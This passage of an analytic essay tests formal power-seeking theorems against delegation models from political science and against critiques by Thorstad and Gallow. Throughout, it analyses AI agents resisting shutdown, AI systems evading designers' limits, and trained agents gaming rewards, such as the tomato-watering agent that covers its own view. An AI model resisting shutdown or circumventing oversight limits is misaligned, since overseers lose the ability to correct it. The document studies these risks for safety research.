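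Whether a ban encourages learning also depends on the kind of information available. Suppose the probabilities in Szalay's three-state example are changed to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Banning the middle action then raises the value of learning the state from 3 to 5.6. But suppose a source has a 4% chance of revealing that the first state has occurred, and otherwise gives no answer. Without the ban, the agent would respond to an answer by switching from the middle action to the first, avoiding a loss of 4, so the source is worth 0.16. With the ban, the agent would already be choosing the first action, so the source is worth nothing. If this were the only source available, the ban would make the uninformed choice worse and remove any reason to learn.

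A principal also has to remove the right option. In *Constraining to Motivate* (2021), officials want to keep their jobs and can choose the status quo, a moderate change or a third option that is the most valuable to an informed official. When learning takes enough effort, officials who have all three options choose the moderate change without learning anything, and keep their jobs. Banning the status quo or the moderate change can make them learn, because an uninformed official is then no longer sure to keep the job. Banning the third option does not, because officials can still keep their jobs by choosing the moderate change, and knowledge becomes less useful to them.

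*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes a model in which banning actions never makes the principal better off. The safest action in that model is the one most likely to be right. Banning it would make the agent learn more, but the principal would lose too much whenever it was the right action. In Szalay's three-state example, by contrast, the middle action is right only a quarter of the time and is safe because it is never far wrong, so an informed agent loses little without it.

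## What changes when someone else decides how many options the agent gets?

A power-seeking theorem compares agents with different rewards in the same environment. The agents all have the same options, and the proof depends on this. A legislature, however, can consider an official's goals before it decides how much discretion to grant, so officials with different goals may have different options. It can also change that decision later, and it may be unable to enforce the limits it sets.

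### The 24 rankings

Suppose an agent can take a job or stay outside it. The job has three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and staying outside has only one, E. If the agent is never indifferent between outcomes, it can rank the four in 24 ways. All 24 rankings belong to one orbit, since we can turn any of them into any other by swapping outcomes.

If the job always offers a free choice among A, B and C, the agent should take it unless E is its favourite. E comes first in six of the 24 rankings, so the other 18 favour the job, as the theorems lead us to expect.

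Now suppose the job has a principal who wants A and can see the agent's ranking. The principal allows all three outcomes if the agent ranks A above B and C, and otherwise allows only A. Agents with a free choice pick A anyway, so everyone who takes the job gets A, and only agents who prefer A to E should take it. Twelve of the 24 possible rankings put A above E, so the tendency to take the job disappears.

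A hostile principal could even reverse this result. If the principal allows only the outcome the agent likes least among A, B and C, the job is worth taking only for agents who rank E last.

| What the principal allows | Rankings that favour the job |
|---|---|
| A, B and C, whatever the ranking | 18 |
| Only A, unless the agent ranks A above B and C | 12 |
| Only the agent's least favourite of A, B and C | 6 |

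One pair of agents shows where the proof fails. An agent that ranks the outcomes E, A, B, C, from best to worst, stays outside even if the job offers a free choice. Swapping E and A gives an agent that ranks them A, E, B, C and would take that job. The proof pairs agents in this way to show that at least as many take the job as stay outside. But the hostile principal offers both agents only C, so both stay outside. The proof requires the job to offer the same menu before and after the swap.

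The power-seeking theorems still apply when the principal reacts only to what the agent does, but not when the agent's options depend on its goals. If a guard locks the workshop whenever the robot runs, we can include the guard in the MDP as part of the rule for which state follows which action. The guard may leave the robot fewer options in some states, but the rule is the same for every reward function.

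In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature knows the official's ideal point and sets the menu based on it. In the three-shock example, the legislature does best by giving D = 1 to any expert whose ideal point is between 0 and 1, and no discretion to an expert whose ideal point is above 1. An expert with an ideal point of 3/2 would use D = 1 to push outcomes up so far that the legislature's average loss would rise from 2/3 to 5/6. This expert is denied discretion despite valuing it more, since they would gain 5/6 from having D = 1 instead of no discretion, while an expert with an ideal point of 1/2 gains only 2/3.

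### When the principal cannot see the agent's goals

A principal who cannot see the agent's ranking has to offer every agent the same menu, so the theorems apply again. The principal still chooses the menu. If it contains only A, 12 rankings favour the job, compared with 16 if it contains A and B and 18 if it contains all three outcomes.

Asking agents about their goals doesn't help if they can lie. Suppose the principal promises a free choice to any agent that claims to like A best. An agent that prefers B can make the same claim, get the free choice and pick B. So every agent can get the full menu, and 18 rankings favour the job.

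A principal who wants A and knows how to specify it would offer only A to everyone. Twelve of the 24 agents would accept and deliver A, whereas only six would deliver it if they could choose freely. Delegation models give the principal a reason to offer more options, because a legislature can require x = 0 but needs an expert who can see the shock in order to cancel it.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature can base an official's discretion on their ideology and expertise but not on their motivation, which it cannot see. It therefore gives a zealot and a slacker with the same expertise the same options, though it may change those options for an official with a different ideal point.

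### Can the legislature keep its promises?

The transition probabilities of an MDP never change, so a robot that gives up reward to reach a room can count on the options there. An official who has put effort into learning a job will get only the discretion that the legislature still wants to grant afterwards. Gailmard and Patty therefore require grants of discretion to be sequentially rational, meaning that each is the legislature's best choice at the time.

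Two conditions, their inequalities 11 and 12, determine whether such grants can support expertise. Write L(D, expert) for the legislature's expected loss when an informed official has discretion D, and L(D, novice) for its loss when the official is uninformed. D₁ and D₂ are the levels the legislature would choose for recruits and for experienced experts if it expected zealots to learn. The legislature prefers expertise to clerkship if

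(2 − zρ) × [z × L(D₁, expert) + (1 − z) × L(D₁, novice)] + zρ × L(D₂, expert) < 2 × L(0, novice).

This is inequality 11. The expression in square brackets is the expected loss from a new recruit. The first period always has a new recruit, and the second has another unless a zealot stays, which happens with probability zρ. The right side is the loss from two periods of clerkship. Substituting these values of D₁ and D₂ into the zealot's condition for learning gives inequality 12.

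In the three-shock example with 40% zealots, D₁ and D₂ are both 1. The left side of inequality 11 is then 1.27 − 0.12ρ and the right side is 1.33, so the legislature wants experts at any level of job security ρ. But if expertise costs 0.7, inequality 12 holds only when ρ is at least 0.8.

Gailmard and Patty argue that the legislature would do no better if it could commit in advance. This is correct when both inequalities hold, because the legislature already gets its preferred level of discretion in each period and zealots learn anyway. But commitment would help when inequality 12 narrowly fails. For example, if ρ is 0.7, promising experienced experts a discretion of 1.11 instead of 1 would lead zealots to learn and reduce the legislature's total loss from 1.33 to about 1.19.

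The legislature would not keep this promise unless it had some way to bind itself. Once an expert had learned the job and stayed, the legislature could reduce its loss for that period from 0.37 to 0.33 by cutting D₂ back to 1. Zealots can foresee this, so the promise alone would not persuade them to learn. Raising D₁ instead needs no promise, but it leaves a slightly larger loss of 1.21 because the higher limit also applies to any replacement.

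The example uses a lower cost of expertise than Gailmard and Patty allow, but the same problem occurs at costs they do allow. With b at 1/10, complete job security and an expertise cost of 0.97, zealots will not learn if D₁ and D₂ are both 1. A binding promise to raise D₂ to 1.02 would make them learn and reduce the legislature's total loss from 1.33 to about 0.74.

The legislature could also keep recruits on a tighter limit, so that promotion is worth more. In the original example, cutting D₁ from 1 to 1/2 raises an expert's gain from staying from 0.25 to about 0.32, because a replacement would make worse policy. But expertise is then worth only 1/3 in the first period instead of 1/2, and no zealot would invest 0.7 in it even with complete job security. Gailmard and Patty also reject such restrictions, though partly because they expect zealots to hand over to recruits who escape the tighter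 limit. That would not happen if the limit applied to all recruits.

### Who leaves when discretion disappears?

If the legislature in Gailmard and Patty's model withdraws discretion from everyone, all zealots leave, whatever their ideal points. With D₁ and D₂ both at 0, an expert makes the same policy as any recruit, so nothing compensates zealots for the lower wage.

Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, predict that moderates are more likely to quit than extremists. They borrow the terms "zealot" and "slacker" but study a different kind of interference. A president and an official each put effort into developing a policy proposal, and each one's effort equals their probability of success. The president then chooses between the successful proposals and the status quo. An official who dislikes the result can quit to avoid helping carry it out, but quitting does not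 stop the policy, and the official gives up the chance to shape policy in the next period.

If the official alone could develop proposals, no official would ever quit, because the president could not impose anything worse than the status quo. Officials start to quit when presidents can develop their own policies.

Suppose that the status quo is 0, a hostile president wants −0.1, and a friendly president would want 1/2. Each kind of president has an even chance of winning the next election. The hostile president succeeds in imposing −0.1. This costs every official with a positive ideal point the same amount, 0.1, because the new policy is 0.1 further away from all of them. But they do not all gain the same amount by waiting:

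- An official with an ideal point of 1/2 expects a second period to be worth about 0.07, and quits.
- An official with an ideal point of 1 or more expects it to be worth about 0.13, and stays.

The extremist has more to gain from a friendly president, since even a large change in policy would be an improvement. Cameron and de Figueiredo call this "wait them out". Very moderate officials may also quit under a president from their own side if the new policy overshoots so far that they prefer the status quo. A few stay because they hope to moderate policy later.

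Slackers stay in this model because it leaves out wages. After several changes of party, an agency may therefore be left with mostly extremists and slackers. Losing moderates also harms later presidents. In the example, a friendly president working with the moderate official would have a 36% chance of getting a new policy, but only a 25% chance if the moderate had quit and a slacker had taken over. The president who drove the moderate out usually belongs to the other party and suffers little of this harm.

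These predictions concern presidents who impose policies, which is not quite the same as narrowing an interval of discretion. They also depend on officials caring about not taking part in bad policies, since otherwise moderates would have no reason to quit. The career records that Bolton and colleagues studied can't settle whether the predictions are right, because they allow comparisons between agencies with different views but don't show whether the moderates within an agency leave first.

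### Can the official break the limit?

Gailmard and Patty assume that the official cannot leave the interval, and Cameron and de Figueiredo rule out sabotage. Without such assumptions, a limit works only if the agent would lose more than it gains by breaking it.

In the three-shock example, the limit binds an expert with D = 1 only when the shock is −1. Breaking the limit in that case would reduce the expert's loss by 1/2, which is an average of 1/6 across the three shocks. An expert who decides after seeing the shock will therefore break the limit unless the expected penalty is at least 1/2. If the legislature notices only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be at least 1.

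The threat of dismissal is not enough to enforce the limit. An expert in the first period gains only 1/4 by staying for a second, or at most 5/12 if they could break the limit again then. An expert in the second period has no later job to lose. The legislature would have to block the policy, reverse it or punish the official in some other way.

Enforcement also affects whether discretion can reward expertise. If officials can ignore their limits without penalty, novices have as much freedom as experts, so the legislature can't offer extra freedom as a reward for expertise. It also can't guard against uninformed officials by setting D = 0.

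An unenforced limit has much the same effect as hidden goals in the 24-ranking example. If the principal allows only A but cannot stop the agent from choosing B or C, all three outcomes are still available to the agent, and the job is the better choice under 18 of the 24 rankings.

A fixed penalty will deter agents with some goals and not others. Suppose a robot is allowed to use one room but can break into either of two others, and the rewards for using the three rooms are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. With no penalty, two thirds of reward functions make breaking in worthwhile. A penalty of 1/2 reduces this to about 21%. Deterring every robot requires a penalty of 1, the full range of the rewards.

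### POWER with several players

Turner and colleagues define POWER for one agent in a fixed environment. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends the definition to Bayesian games, in which each player has a type that can affect their rewards, and players are uncertain about each other's types. All players act at the same time. A player's POWER is the reward they can expect if they choose the best action for each of their possible types while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

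The main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose two people each show one side of a coin. One wins a point if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time and has a POWER of 1. But the second could win every time by switching to tails, so their POWER is also 1. Their POWER adds up to 2, although there is only one point to win. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2, and the total falls to 1.

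The proof uses the fact that a player's best response would always earn them at least as much as they actually get, and that actual rewards always add up to the same total. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players get better, because each one makes fewer mistakes for the others to exploit. When one reader objected that this was obvious, Turner, who supervised the project, replied that it had not been obvious in advance. Turner had at first expected total POWER to be the same for all strategies.

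Agents can also get in each other's way without having opposite goals. Suppose two robots with unrelated goals must choose among three rooms, each with space for one robot, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The robot that chooses first has an expected reward of 3/4. The other has two rooms left, so its expected reward is 2/3. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) looks at larger environments and at physical interactions between agents.

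Common-payoff games, in which all players have identical incentives, are at the other extreme. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats these and constant-sum games as the two limiting cases of a more general relation between alignment and the scarcity of POWER. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards all have as much POWER as they would in the best case, but this is true only if they coordinate well. Suppose two robots both get 2 if they meet in the workshop, 1 if they meet at the desk and 0 if they miss each other. If both are going to the desk, neither can get more than 1 by changing only its own plan, although both could get 2 in the workshop.

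We can treat a principal as another player, but the result depends on what we hold fixed. Once a legislature has committed to a rule, we can measure the official's options under that rule. If the legislature would respond to the official's choice, holding the legislature's action fixed will give the wrong answer. Stavrianos left sequential games for later work.

In a comment on the post, Turner mentioned another kind of power that the definition leaves out. Two drivers are heading towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and so wins by having fewer options. This could never happen to a robot alone in a building, because its surroundings do not react to how many options it has.

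An AI system may also decide how many options people have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes giving AI systems the objective of increasing a measure of human power without fully maximizing it. The paper cautiously suggests that this might be safer than having them pursue a utility function directly.

### Limiting an AI whose goals are unknown

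Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a principal, here the designer of an AI system, who has to set limits without knowing the agent's goals. The AI decides which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 to the designer if the patient benefits and −1 if the treatment harms them, and not treating is worth 0. The AI wants either what the designer wants or the exact opposite. The designer can't tell which, so both kinds of AI get the same menu of options.

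The designer can limit the AI by fixing the share of patients it must treat in each group and by restricting how much its inputs can reveal about who will benefit. The designer judges each combination of these limits by its best case, where the AI is aligned and the inputs are as useful as possible, and its worst case, where the AI is hostile and the inputs help it do harm.

Fixing the share of people treated is not enough to improve the trade-off. Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit, and the AI may choose any 4/9 of the group to treat. With unrestricted inputs, an aligned AI could treat everyone who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a hostile AI could treat only people who would be worse off, for a payoff of −4/9. Halving the number of treatments halves both figures, so the designer still risks one unit of loss for each unit of possible gain.

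Restricting the inputs improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the inputs can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but never that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. The AI must treat 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI can still treat only people who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile AI has to choose patients with at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, so the worst payoff is −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

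This restriction is asymmetric because an aligned AI and a hostile one need different information. In a group where most people should not have the treatment, an aligned AI mainly needs to find the exceptions who should, while information about who would suffer most is more useful to a hostile AI. The designer should therefore let the AI identify clear benefit but not clear harm. In a group where most people should have the treatment, the designer should do the reverse.

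Fudenberg and Liang also find that the designer should rely on the AI most readily in groups where the chance of benefiting is close to one half. In their example, this chance is 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 7/10 for those aged 40–75 and 1/10 for the oldest group. The designer puts weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best case, so a higher η means more caution. We calculate that the designer should stop using the AI for the oldest group when η reaches about 0.56, for the middle group at about 0.71 and for the youngest at 0.90.

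The designer could instead ask the AI to report how the inputs relate to benefit, then treat everyone whose reported chance of benefiting is at least one half. This can never improve the trade-off, because a hostile AI could then also manipulate how many people receive the treatment.

This designer gives up some information to make a hostile agent less dangerous, whereas Gailmard and Patty's legislature gives up some control to get a better-informed official. The designer has to know how much the inputs can reveal, but Fudenberg and Liang themselves stress that AI systems can find patterns their designers cannot check. A system that learned more from a medical image than the designer expected could get around the intended limit without breaking any rule. The model also assumes that the AI treats exactly the required number of patients. Whether it does is easier to audit than individual decisions,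 but some harm may already have occurred by then.

### Options and reach

Delegating to an agent can change which decisions come up, as well as who makes them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's reach, meaning the range of problems it can get access to, from its accuracy, which concerns its beliefs, and its alignment, which concerns its values.

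Under some technical conditions, a principal should let an agent make every possible decision only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. This means that a principal who learned exactly what the agent believes and values would come to agree with the agent's preferences between actions.

Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. An underconfident forecaster will say 60% if it is certain to rain and 40% if it is certain not to. For bets on rain alone, the principal never does worse on average by letting the forecaster decide, whatever the price of the bet. They would still disagree about some bets, though. If the forecaster says 60%, the principal would pay 0.90 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, but the forecaster would refuse.

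Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of reach by describing two people, Alice and Bob, with the same beliefs and values. Each will come across one box and can open it or leave it. Opening it brings its contents, which may be a loss, and leaving it brings nothing. Alice may come across any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob may come across any of these or two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each person is equally likely to come across any box within their reach, Alice can expect 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Alice should therefore let Bob act for her, and would still gain if he charged a fee of 1.

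Bob can come across every box that Alice can, plus two more, but he does not choose which one he gets. If the two extra boxes were not worth opening, his average would fall to 0.4. Unlike extra options on a menu, which an agent can ignore, extra problems can take the place of better ones. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose abilities lead it into high-stakes automated negotiations that people would never have faced. Even a principal who trusted the system's judgment completely might not want to delegate if it would usually face worse problems.

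## For which goals do the results hold, and do AI systems have such goals?

The power-seeking theorems cover every reward function, but their conclusions hold only for most of them. Gailmard and Patty consider two kinds of official and work out what each will do. To apply either result to an AI system, we need to know something about the goals it learned in training.

### Most goals and likely goals

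The theorems hold an environment fixed and compare the reward functions in an orbit, which are the functions we get by swapping rewards among states. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when we know exactly which reward function an agent has. But the results then describe the variants of that function, so we still have to solve the MDP to find out what the agent will do.

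Gailmard and Patty do derive how agents behave. Their conclusions hold across a range of wages, costs and shocks, but they derive them only for a very narrow set of goals, those they assign to zealots and slackers.

Spatial models allow only a small share of the ways an agent could rank outcomes. Suppose a policy can have five outcomes, numbered from −2 to 2. An agent that is never indifferent can rank them in 120 ways. In a spatial model, outcomes get worse as we move away from the agent's favourite in either direction, and only 16 of the 120 rankings have this property. With ten outcomes, only 512 of more than 3.6 million rankings do.

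A claim can be true of most rankings but false of most of these 16. Suppose one post always delivers outcome 0, and another lets its holder choose between −2 and 2. The second post's menu contains a copy of the first post's menu plus one extra option, and 80 of the 120 rankings place −2 or 2 above 0. But only 4 of the 16 spatial rankings do. Every agent whose favourite is 0 prefers the first post, and so do most agents whose favourite is −1 or 1.

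Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count weights every member of an orbit equally, although some members may be more likely in practice.

### Agents that do not care about outcomes

A slacker, who cares about pay and effort but not about policy, assigns the same reward to every policy outcome. Swapping rewards between outcomes therefore leaves the reward function unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, which values every menu equally. When Turner and colleagues count how many reward functions in an orbit favor each menu, the slacker's counts for neither.

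Tarsney gives probability zero to agents with no preference between any outcomes, on the grounds that they have, in effect, no final goals. Turner and Tadepalli also exclude constant rewards from one part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards depend on the items the player holds at the end. With constant rewards, they say, training would produce agents that never leave the first room.

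Leaving indifferent agents out makes little difference when extra options have no drawback. Suppose 40 of 100 recruits are zealots and 60 are slackers. If we offer them all more discretion at the same wage, 40 are in favour and nobody is against. If the wage is slightly lower, the zealots may still accept, but all 60 slackers refuse, because they are indifferent to discretion and even a tiny drawback is enough to decide their choice.

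In Gailmard and Patty's model, the result can depend on how many agents are slackers. In the three-shock example, the legislature gives new recruits no discretion unless more than a third of them are zealots.

But a slacker still cares about some things. If we describe outcomes in enough detail to include the official's pay, the slacker has an ordinary utility function and gets a vote like anyone else. Similarly, an AI system whose goals concern only the current conversation would be a slacker about everything that happens afterwards, and would gain nothing from options it could use only later.

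### What if goals are random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. Gallow describes outcomes in enough detail to include the agent's own choice, so the agent can have desires about that choice as well as its effects. For example, an agent calculating the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, even if the attempt would succeed.

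Gallow's random desires meet three conditions. No outcome is expected to be better than any other, each outcome is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as worse by that amount, and how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the others. If no later choices follow either of two acts, an agent with such desires is equally likely to prefer either one.

When three or more acts are available, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution. It happens because a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to be close to the middle and is less likely to be the best or worst available. Suppose the agent can choose between two certain outcomes and an even gamble between two others. Each certain outcome has about a 35% chance of being the best choice,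 and the gamble has about 30%.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, suppose an agent can stop now or continue and later choose between two outcomes. If all three outcomes are certain, each is equally likely to be the best, so continuing is better two times in three. This agrees with the power-seeking theorems. But if each later choice leads with equal probability to any of a hundred outcomes of its own, the chance that continuing is better falls to about 52%.

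In an online comment, Gallow describes biases both for and against plans that involve seeking power. More plans involve seeking power than don't, so the best plan is more likely to be one that does. But an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it is as likely to prefer any one plan to another as the reverse.

A bias against leaving things to chance also doesn't always favour the usual examples of power. An agent that improves its own thinking may not know what it will choose afterwards. If an agent is highly disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction. Gallow concludes that random desires provide at best weak support for the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe. The study does support another of Bostrom's predictions, that agents will tend to protect their existing desires.

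### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

One of Thorstad's three objections to using the power-seeking theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk is what he calls premise shifting. He argues that the theorems do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. At most, they support a different premise, that agents already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity would resist being shut down. This premise counters the view that we could simply switch a dangerous system off, but it does not show that the system would be dangerous in the first place.

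The best reply is that the shutdown result is broader than Thorstad's premise. It applies to most variants of any reward function, including functions that have nothing to do with controlling people. If systems with harmless goals resisted shutdown, their designers would lose an important way to correct mistakes. But this reply does not establish how far a system would go to avoid shutdown.

We can work this out in the earlier example of a robot with nine lasting states and uniform rewards between 0 and 1, where avoiding shutdown is the better choice for 90% of reward functions. Now suppose that avoiding shutdown would harm people, and that the robot counts this harm as a loss of k on the same scale. The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is then

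0.9 − k + k¹⁰/10.

If k is 1/2, the share is 40%. Adding states raises it only slightly, because it always stays below 1 − k, which is 50% here. A robot with a million places to go would still accept shutdown about half the time.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without wanting to wipe out all its rivals, since it may value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly. An AI system could likewise want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

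Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems do not establish this, and they say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow adds that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition, so an agent might reasonably prefer to have fewer.

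Tarsney gives an example in which a person can have power without taking it from anyone else. Several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping that another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. But this depends on their willingness to give way. If people insist on different things, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot block it.

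Whether avoiding shutdown leads an agent to disempower people depends on how much it minds harming them and whether they obstruct its goals, neither of which the theorems establish.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count options. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so most variants of any reward function favour going in.

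Suppose we replace the shutdown state in the previous example with 81 Dreamland states, each with its own independent reward. The robot can then stay in any of 90 states, and the best one is in Dreamland 90% of the time. The robot will therefore usually put itself permanently out of action, by the same kind of counting argument we used to show that it would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad argues that neither possible response to Dreamland supports the concern that agents will avoid shutdown. If agents would enter Dreamland, we could remove the danger by telling them about it. If they would instead see that all its states are much the same, we cannot predict what they will do from the number of states, so we should not conclude that they will avoid shutdown merely because it is a single state.

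The best reply is to count the features that an agent's goals depend on, rather than states. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this for Montezuma's Revenge, where they base rewards on the items in the player's inventory. Two screens that show the same items then get the same reward, so duplicating screens does not create more goals. If the robot cared only about effects outside Dreamland, all 81 states would count as one, and it would avoid Dreamland 90% of the time.

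This fixes the count, but someone has to decide which features matter to the agent. That decision is an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to require very few such assumptions.

Delegation models avoid the problem by measuring the distance between policies. If we give an official new policies that are each within 0.001 of one already available, they can bring the outcome at most 0.001 closer to the official's ideal point, however many we add. A larger D is valuable because it lets the official reach outcomes far from the existing ones, not because the interval contains more points.

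In the robot example, the same assumption could be that the rewards in Dreamland differ from one another by at most 0.01. Replacing shutdown with Dreamland would then raise the chance that the robot goes there from 10% to no more than 11%, however large Dreamland is.

Delegation models can use distance to compare goals only because they assume that an official cares about where outcomes fall on a line. We have no such line for an AI system with unknown goals. Counting sheep and counting goats seem almost identical to us, but we can't say whether the system would find them similar without knowing its goals.

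### Could the agent easily have had a different goal?

Thorstad calls the third objection motivational inertness. An agent acts on the goals it has, so variants of those goals do not affect what it does. If shutting down is best under a robot's reward function, the robot will shut down, even if staying on is best under most other reward functions in the orbit.

A tic-tac-toe example in Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates the problem. In one position, one move keeps five possible endings open, while each of the other five ends the game. If the rewards for the ten endings are random and the player is patient, the move that continues the game has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10% chance. But a player who wants to win needs to know which endings are wins, and can't learn that by counting them.

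Even if this objection is right, we might be unsure which goal an agent will end up with. Someone could argue that a robot with a shutdown-friendly goal was lucky, because slightly different training would have given it another member of the orbit. Thorstad replies with the example of a person choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which the person values at 1, and robbing her, which the person values at −100. Swapping these values gives someone who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that the person could easily have turned out that way.

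If the person could also blackmail or murder the old lady, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values would make some crime the best choice, but the person would be no more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects a capable AI system with reasonably good training to resemble this person more than it resembles a random member of the orbit.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking if we know nothing else about it, but that we know designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that designers may still find it hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking.

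A better reply is that if a small change to the rewards would turn an agent that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it, a property called retargetability, then the alternative goals are real possibilities. However, a training method that responds well to its rewards should also make it easier for designers to get the goal they want. Retargetability also doesn't show how often training will produce other goals.

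The chance that the robot avoids shutdown depends far more on the reliability of training than on the number of options. Suppose training produces the intended, shutdown-friendly goal 95% of the time, and otherwise picks the robot's goal at random from the orbit. With nine other states to choose from, the chance that the robot avoids shutdown is 5% × 9/10, or 4.5%. With 999 other states, it is about 5%.

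Even a small probability may be worth worrying about if the possible harm is large enough. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

Gailmard and Patty avoid this objection by specifying what each official wants, but they face a similar question about how common each type of official is. Their model shows what follows if 40% of recruits are zealots, but checking that figure requires evidence from outside the model.

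### Goals that fit the training

The next step was to consider only goals that training might produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then must choose, in a new situation, between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

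A small example shows how much training can leave open. Suppose a robot has learned that shutdown is worth 0.95, but has never seen the nine rooms it can now enter. If its learned goal gives each new room a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one room is worth more than shutdown is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. With a hundred new rooms, the chance is more than 99%. Every such assignment of rewards is consistent with the robot's training.

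The assumption that the new rewards are independent is crucial. A system that had understood why its designers valued shutdown would probably apply the same reasoning to the new rooms. Thorstad argues that this kind of understanding should improve as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. Krakovna and Kramar's result does not settle whether it will. *The Veto Variable* (2026) classifies the result as analytic rather than experimental, and argues that it replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with one about which goals agents learn.

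*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines the opposite case, an agent that does not resist shutdown, and how fragile this good behaviour is. It represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. In the example above, the robot's behaviour is quite fragile because it depends on how many new rooms there are.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post on power-seeking, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The problem was that the original theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In actual reinforcement learning, rewards change a neural network during training, and nothing guarantees that the resulting system will try to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained in.

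If Turner is right, an orbit of reward functions is not an orbit of trained agents' goals. The mathematics could still apply to goals that a system has learned and represents internally. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. We would then need to know how changing the rewards changes the goals, which the theorems do not cover.

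### What trained agents have learned to want

Experiments with simple agents show that training can produce goals nobody intended, but these goals are not random. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and also learned to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The agent seems to have learned to value keys as an end, rather than as a means of opening chests. Someone who saw only the collecting might think it was building up its options, since each key lets it open another chest, but an agent that wanted keys for this reason would eventually use them. The power-seeking theorems do not explain this behaviour, though it could still cause problems.

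Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible in an environment with many trees. In new environments, this led to deforestation. A patient agent that wanted to keep its options open would have left some trees standing.

A third agent was supposed to water tomatoes and lost reward for every dry tomato it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Although the agent avoided information, its behavior does not contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem assumes that looking does not itself reduce reward, and here seeing a dry tomato did.

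In all these cases, the goal the agent learned is closely related to its training task. If this is typical, a random member of the orbit is a poor model of the goal an agent learns when training goes wrong. Thorstad also points out that many known examples involve very simple systems, which had no way to learn what their designers meant.

Language models have some idea of what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up its research, and the model refused because this would cause unnecessary harm. This shows that the model could recognise a bad way of pursuing a stated goal. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do as an agent with real tools and a long task, because describing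 the right action is easier than carrying it out when it conflicts with the task.

Seeing a model avoid shutdown would not be enough to show that it values options either. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* gives the example of a language model in a program such as AutoGPT, which lets it plan and carry out tasks. The model might reason that it is more likely to complete its task if it keeps running. It would then avoid shutdown to achieve one known goal, and extra options would be useful only if they helped with that goal.

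An agent might also have learned to treat shutdown as bad in itself. *The Veto Variable* says that power-seeking has been proved or measured in small, simplified settings, but that it is an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

An experiment could help to separate these motives by varying what the agent has left to do:

| Reason for avoiding shutdown | After the current task is finished | If more kinds of later task become possible |
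|---|---|---|
| To finish the current task | The agent stops resisting | No change |
| To keep options for later tasks | The agent still resists | Resistance increases |
| Because shutdown is bad in itself | The agent still resists | No change |

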